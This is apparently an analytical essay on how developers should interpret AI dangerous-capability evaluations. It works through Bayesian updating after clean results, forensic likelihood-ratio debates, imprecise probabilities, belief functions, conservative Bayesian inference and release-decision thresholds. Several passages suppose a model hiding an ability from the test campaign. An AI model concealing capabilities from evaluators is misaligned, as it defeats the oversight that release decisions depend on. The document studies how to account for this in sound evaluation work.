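A forecast of an evaluation's result combines a judgement about the model with a judgement about the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned novices access either to language models or only to the internet. The novices worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Someone who forecasts a small difference between the groups may think that the models know little biology, that novices will use them badly, or that eight weeks is too short for the benefit to appear. A correct forecast would not show which of these beliefs was right.

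In the invented example, the chance that the evaluation reports the ability is

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%

The first term comes from models that have the ability and the second from false alarms. Now suppose that a second expert thinks the model is more likely to have the ability but has a lower opinion of the test:

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the ability | 20% | 40% |
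| Detection probability | 80% | 42.5% |
| False-alarm probability | 5% | 5% |
| Forecast that the evaluation reports the ability | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of the ability after a clean result | 5% | 29% |

The two experts make the same forecast, so they would get the same score however many similar models the developer tested. But after a clean result, their estimates of the danger differ almost sixfold. Investigating every reported ability would do little to show which expert is right, because the first expects 80% of the reports to be genuine and the second expects 85%. The developer could only find out from the capable models that get a clean result, and nobody can identify those models.

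Scores on such forecasts can still show that an expert is overconfident. But a good record doesn't show that the expert understands how tests fail, because an expert can earn one just by following AI progress closely.

A developer can remove most of this ambiguity by asking for forecasts about reference models. The only uncertainty left is whether the campaign will find the ability. For 20 runs, the first expert should predict about 16 detections and the second eight or nine. If the campaign then detects the ability in 15 of them, the first expert's figure is far more plausible, at least for the forms of the ability that the reference models have.

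## Deciding when the likelihood is known only within a range

Even after runs on reference models, an expert may be willing to say only that the campaign's detection probability lies between 50% and 90%. With the usual 20% prior and 5% false-alarm probability, the chance that the model has the ability after a clean result would then lie between 2.6% (if detection is 90%) and 11.6% (if it is 50%). Some statisticians would accept this range as an honest report of what the expert knows, while others would call it unfinished and ask for one number. Forensic scientists have argued over this at length, because many of them give likelihood ratios to courts.

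### One ratio or a range of ratios

A forensic examiner might tell a court that a DNA match is a thousand times more probable if the suspect left the stain than if a stranger did. The usual advice is for each juror to multiply their own prior odds by a thousand. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that Bayes' rule contains no such step, because it describes how one person's beliefs should fit together. A juror who uses the examiner's ratio mixes two people's beliefs, which is safe only if the juror's own ratio would have been close to the examiner's.

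The two ratios can differ even when the juror and the examiner agree about every physical fact, because a likelihood ratio usually depends on prior probabilities. If the suspect did not leave the stain, a brother or a stranger might have, and the juror and the examiner may weight these possibilities differently. The same problem arises with the forms an ability can take. In the earlier example, changing the weights on those forms raised the average miss probability from 20% to 35%.

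Lund and Iyer therefore want examiners to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. In their main example, an examiner measures how strongly glass bends light, ten times on a broken window and five times on fragments found on a suspect. The ratio depends on how much the measurements vary within one window, and a textbook analysis assumes that this variation follows a bell curve of known width. Lund and Iyer instead consider any curve that fits 49 measurements from a single window well enough to pass a standard test. They order the assumptions about the curve from weakest (any continuous curve) to strongest (the textbook's bell curve) and give a range of ratios at several levels. The ratio changed substantially with the choice of curve, even though they tried only a small subset of the curves that fit.

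A developer could do the same with the earlier 18 detections in 20 runs on reference models:

| What the developer assumes | Detection probability | Chance of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| The new model resembles the reference models | 86% | 3.5% |
| Resemblance is at least 60% probable, and without it detection is 30% | 64% to 86% | 8.7% to 3.5% |
| Resemblance is at least 60% probable, and without it detection could be anything | 52% to 92% | 11.3% to 2.1% |

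The 30% was a judgement with no data behind it. Dropping it widens the final range from about 5 percentage points to 9.

In *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty*, Taroni, Bozza and colleagues defend reporting a single number. An examiner can be unsure what share of a population has a given DNA profile, but a probability measures the examiner's own uncertainty, so it already includes that doubt. The examiner weights each possible share by its plausibility and reports the average, much as the developer averaged over detection rates to get 86%. Two numbers would express two different degrees of belief, which nobody can hold at once. Taroni and colleagues also note that nobody has explained how a juror should multiply prior odds by an interval. Reporting only the cautious end of the interval doesn't help, because the choice of that end is arbitrary.

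Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues add in *Reframing the debate* that a person who puts a probability on a probability would need a third to express doubt about the second, and so on without end. They would still let experts say how much data they had. The two papers have the same four authors but are not fully consistent, since one refers to an unknown true value of the likelihood ratio and the other denies that a true probability exists.

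For a single clean result, the range affects the probability that the model has the ability only through its average, as defenders of using one number argue. An expert who finds every detection rate from 50% to 90% equally plausible has an average of 70%, which leaves a 7.3% chance of the ability. With several results, the rest of the range matters too. If three campaigns share the same unknown detection rate, the probability that a capable model passes all three is the average of the cubed miss probabilities, 3.9%. Cubing the average miss probability would give only 2.7%.

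A single number also doesn't show how much new evidence would change it. By the earlier rule, (k + 1)/(n + 2), three detections in three runs give a detection probability of 80%, and so do 79 detections in 98 runs. If the next run is a miss, the estimate based on three runs falls to 67%, while the one based on 98 runs falls only to 79%. A developer deciding whether to pay for another run needs to know how many runs the estimate is based on.

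The dispute is also about whose uncertainty counts. Lund and Iyer (2022) argue in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* that a person who hears an expert's ratio should treat it as new evidence and ask how probable it is that the expert would have given this ratio under each hypothesis. Suppose an expert reads the logs of clean campaigns and gives a likelihood ratio for each. In past trials on reference models, the expert gave a ratio of 0.04 for 5% of the capable models and 30% of the incapable ones. Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.04 would lower a 20% prior probability that a model is capable to 1%. Given the expert's record, however, the likelihood ratio of the statement is 0.05/0.30 = 0.17, which lowers the probability only to 4%. Lund and Iyer would therefore rather see an expert's performance on known cases than the expert's personal ratio.

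*A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018) says that Lund and Iyer misunderstand the approach, and that nobody expects a court to accept an expert's ratio without examining it. But Lund and Iyer quote several texts that come close to expecting this. In one from 1992, the expert tells the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Bernard Robertson, who co-wrote that text, also signed the 2018 response. *Uncertainty and LR* (2016) disagrees with Taroni and colleagues about how to treat uncertainty, although both consider likelihood ratios the best way to evaluate forensic evidence.

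Someone who has to act on a clean result needs a single probability, even if it is uncertain. An evaluator who reports to a developer or regulator should also show which assumptions the probability depends on, because the reader may reject some of them. Lund and Iyer do not say how narrow a range has to be to be usable, so a reader given a range still needs a way to use it.

### Calculating with a range

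The simplest method is sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs. Bozza, Taroni and Aitken (2026), in *In Defence of Subjectivity*, use it to answer the complaint that a judge's prior is subjective. They still want the expert to supply a likelihood ratio, but a reader may doubt the expert's view of a test as much as a judge's prior. For the invented example, varying both gives:

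| Detection probability | Prior 10% | Prior 20% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 11.6% | 18.4% |
| 70% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 11.9% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The table takes minutes to produce, but it does not show how plausible each cell is. Someone who thinks 18.4% is far-fetched cannot express that in the table, and the analyst can make the range look narrow by choosing narrow inputs.

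In the statistician Peter Walley's theory, the range is the expert's belief itself, rather than a check on it. The expert names two prices for de Finetti's $1 ticket on the evaluation, described earlier: the most they would pay for it and the least they would sell it for. An expert who would buy at 50 cents and sell at 90 cents, but refuses to trade in between, puts the detection probability at 50% to 90%. This answers the objection that nobody can hold two degrees of belief at once, because the gap between the prices is only the range in which the expert declines to bet.

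The analyst updates by applying Bayes' rule to every combination of prior and likelihoods that the expert allows, and keeps every resulting probability. With the inputs in the table, these range from 1.2% to 18.4% after a clean result. One option is clearly better than another only if it is better across the whole range. If releasing the model is better at 1.2% and delaying it is better at 18.4%, the method does not determine which to choose.

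Using sets of probabilities can also give odd results. An expert who allows every prior from 0 to 100% will still have that range after any number of clean results, unless capable models can never pass. Or suppose the developer is sure of the 20% prior but has no idea what the test's detection probability is. A clean result would leave a range from 0 to 20.8%, and a reported ability would leave one from 0 to 83%. The developer knows in advance that either result will replace an exact figure with a range, which statisticians call dilation. Critics take this as a reason to reject the method, since the developer could keep the exact figure by not looking at the result. Defenders can answer that a result from a test of unknown quality ought to leave people unsure what to think.

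In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends a different pair of figures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. In Lohn's example, someone has seen three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars, and the gap between the two figures is due to ignorance of those faces.

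An expert on the campaign might say that the evidence gives 50% support for the campaign catching a capable model and 10% for it missing one, with the other 40% unknown. Belief in detection is then 50% and plausibility is 90%, the same range as before. Giving both numbers distinguishes an expert with strong evidence on each side from one with hardly any evidence, though both might say 70% if asked for a single number.

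Combining experts' judgements is difficult. Suppose two experts each assign 50% to a result, 10% against it, and leave 40% uncommitted. Dempster's rule, the best-known method, multiplies their figures, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. Belief rises to 72%, while plausibility stays at 90%. This makes sense if the experts have independent evidence, but not if both have only read the same test plan. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging, which would leave belief at 50%.

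Dempster's rule can also give absurd answers when experts conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that the ability would appear under ordinary prompting, another is 99% sure that it would need better tools, and each puts the remaining 1% on the model hiding it. Hiding is the only possibility that neither expert excludes, so the rule gives it a belief of 100%. Yager's rule, which Lohn also describes, assigns the conflict to ignorance and gives hiding a belief of 0.01%.

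Lohn acknowledges that the methods can give paradoxical answers, that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, and that they may be as hard to judge as probabilities. Converting them into a single probability also requires a convention. Lohn's formula divides the support for detection by the total support for and against it, which gives 50/60, or 83%. Splitting the unknown 40% equally would give 70%. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the ability is 4.2% using Lohn's formula and 7.3% using the equal split. The figures are useful for explaining why experts disagree, but a developer should not base a release decision on them without saying which convention it used.

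### The worst case that fits what the expert said

Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor, often have a test record with no failures and an assessor who won't commit to a full probability distribution. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor makes only one or two statements, and the method finds the most pessimistic distribution that agrees with them.

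For example, an assessor might be 99% confident that the software fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the failure rate has a 99% probability of being exactly one in 10,000 and a 1% probability of being 100%. The probability that the software fails on the next demand is then

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.01%

This is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's 1% doubt.

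Now suppose an expert is 90% confident that the campaign would detect at least 80% of capable models, and won't say more. The worst case is a 90% chance that it detects exactly 80% and a 10% chance that it detects none:

miss probability = 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 1 = 28%

A clean result then leaves at most a 6.9% chance that the model has the ability, if the prior and the false-alarm probability are right.

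If the developer then runs the campaign on ten reference models that resemble the new one and detects the ability every time, the worst-case miss probability drops from 28% to 20.3%, because a campaign that never detects anything could not have produced that record. No further runs can bring it below 20%, because the expert's statement is consistent with a detection rate of exactly 80%. The uniform prior used earlier would give a miss probability of 8.3% after the same ten runs. To benefit from a longer record, the expert has to add a statement about higher rates, such as being 50% confident that the campaign detects at least 95%.

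The four methods require different things from the expert:

| Method | What the expert supplies | Chance of the ability after a clean result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Plausible values for each input | 1.2% to 18.4% | Treats every value alike |
| Sets of probabilities | Buying and selling prices for bets | 1.2% to 18.4% | May not favour either option |
| Belief and plausibility | Evidence for and against detection | 2.6% to 11.6% | Depends on how experts are combined |
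| Conservative Bayesian inference | One claim and the confidence in it | At most 6.9% | Can be very pessimistic |

The prior varies from 10% to 30% in the first two rows and stays at 20% in the others. The belief row treats belief and plausibility as bounds on the detection probability.

### When a result would change the decision

Whether any of these ranges is too wide depends on the decision. Kaur derives a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model costs 100 times as much as needlessly delaying a safe one. Release then has the lower expected cost only if the odds that the model has the ability are at most 1 to 100, which is a probability of about 1%. By Bayes' rule,

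highest acceptable likelihood ratio = 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds) = 1 / (100 × 0.25) = 0.04

The loss ratio is 100. With a 5% false-alarm probability, the miss probability can be at most 0.04 × 0.95 = 3.8%, so the campaign has to detect at least 96.2% of capable models. The expert's entire range, from 50% to 90%, is below this break-even value, so this decision doesn't require a narrower range.

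Even the 80% in the invented example falls well short. Before the evaluation, the developer should delay the model because a 20% chance of the ability is far above 1%. The chance is 5% after a clean result and 80% after a reported ability, so the developer should delay in both cases. The evaluation therefore has no value for this decision, although a clean result lowers the probability of danger by three quarters.

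Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much it lowers the expected loss from the best choice. If needlessly delaying a safe model is a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous one is a loss of 100, delaying all of the earlier 1,000 models gives a total loss of 800 units, because 800 of them lack the ability. Releasing every model with a clean result would put 40 dangerous models into use and needlessly delay 40 safe ones, for a total loss of 4,040 units. The developer does better to ignore the evaluation and delay every model. With a detection probability of 99%, only two dangerous models would be released and the total loss would be 240 units, so the evaluation would reduce the loss by 560 units.

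The same reasoning gives the value of learning more about the test. Suppose experts think the detection probability is equally likely to be 90% or 99%. The average, 94.5%, is below the break-even value, so they would advise delaying every model. If runs on reference models could show which figure was right, the developer would have a 50% chance of saving 560 units, so the runs would be worth up to 280 units. If the two possible figures were instead 50% and 90%, the runs would be worth nothing for this decision, because the experts would advise delay either way.

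The break-even detection probability depends heavily on the loss ratio and the prior:

| Prior | Loss ratio 10 | Loss ratio 100 | Loss ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Release even without a test | 82% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 62% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 99.1% | 99.9% |

With a prior of 5% and a loss ratio of 10, the developer would release the model even without an evaluation, so a clean result would change nothing. The evaluation could still be useful, because a reported ability would stop the release if the detection probability were above 9.5%. A break-even value of 62% or 82% falls within the expert's range, so in those cases the developer has a reason to press for a better answer.

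A campaign that can't change the decision alone may change it when combined with others. Two independent clean campaigns would give a likelihood ratio of 0.044, just above the limit of 0.04, and three would give 0.009. But if a common cause lets more than 4% of capable models pass every such campaign, no number of clean results will bring the likelihood ratio down to 0.04.

### Asking whether detection exceeds the break-even value

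An expert who can't choose between 70% and 80% may easily say that the campaign would miss more than 38 of every 1,000 capable models. This question is often easier because the expert only has to judge whether the answer is above or below a threshold. The developer has to supply the threshold, and Kaur wants the developer to report the loss ratio and prior odds used to set it.

However, a plain yes can be misleading. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that the campaign detects 99% of capable models, but sees a 10% chance that it detects only 50%, perhaps because the model might hide the ability. The expert might well answer that detection exceeds 96.2%, since it probably does. But the average detection rate across the two cases is 94.1%, which is too low for release. Under conservative Bayesian inference, if an expert has more than 3.8% doubt about the claim and won't say what the detection rate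 would be if it is wrong, the worst case always rules out release.

The lottery described earlier avoids this problem. The facilitator asks whether the expert would rather bet that the campaign will catch a randomly chosen capable model, or that a ball drawn from an urn of 962 red and 38 white balls will be red. The expert's choice reflects every doubt about the detection rate, including the 10% chance that it is 50%. The facilitator should ask about several urns in random order without saying which one matches the release threshold, because an expert who knows the threshold may be tempted to aim for it, like Edwards's students who could see the system's odds.

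Sometimes experts also can't say whether the likelihood is above or below the break-even point. This matters little if their estimates are close to that point, because the two options then have similar expected losses. At a detection probability of 95%, the expected loss per 1,000 models is 240 units higher for releasing after a clean result than for delaying them all. At 80%, it is 3,240 units higher.

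A break-even value near 100% is a more serious problem. At a loss ratio of 100, the value is 96.2%, and showing with 95% confidence that detection is at least that high takes 78 runs on reference models without a miss. At a loss ratio of 1,000, the value is 99.6%, and it takes about 790. No expert is likely to have watched that many runs, so a confident yes would come from a general impression of the test. The runs also wouldn't show how often a new model hides its ability in ways the reference models don't. At a loss ratio of 100, an expert can honestly say yes only if they put the share of undetectable models below 4%.

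The break-even value may also be uncertain. Testers have no special knowledge of the harm a dangerous model would do or the loss a delay would cause, so someone else has to judge the loss ratio. If that ratio could be anywhere from 30 to 300, the break-even value could be anywhere from 87% to 99%. An expert who is sure that the detection probability is 95% then can't tell the developer whether to release the model.

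The developer can look for another option instead of asking the experts to be more certain. Suppose it could release the model only to a few customers whose access it can withdraw. The loss would then be 10 units instead of 100 if the model is dangerous, and 0.4 units instead of the 1 unit for a full delay if the model is safe. A limited release beats a delay when the odds that the model has the ability are at most 0.06, which requires a likelihood ratio of at most 0.24 and a detection probability of at least 77.2%. The 80% in the invented example meets this threshold, but the expert's range of 50% to 90% includes values that don't, so the choice depends on where in that range the true value lies. Compared with delaying all 1,000 models, a limited release of those with clean results would reduce the total loss by 256 units if the detection probability were 90% and increase it by 544 units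 if the probability were 50%.
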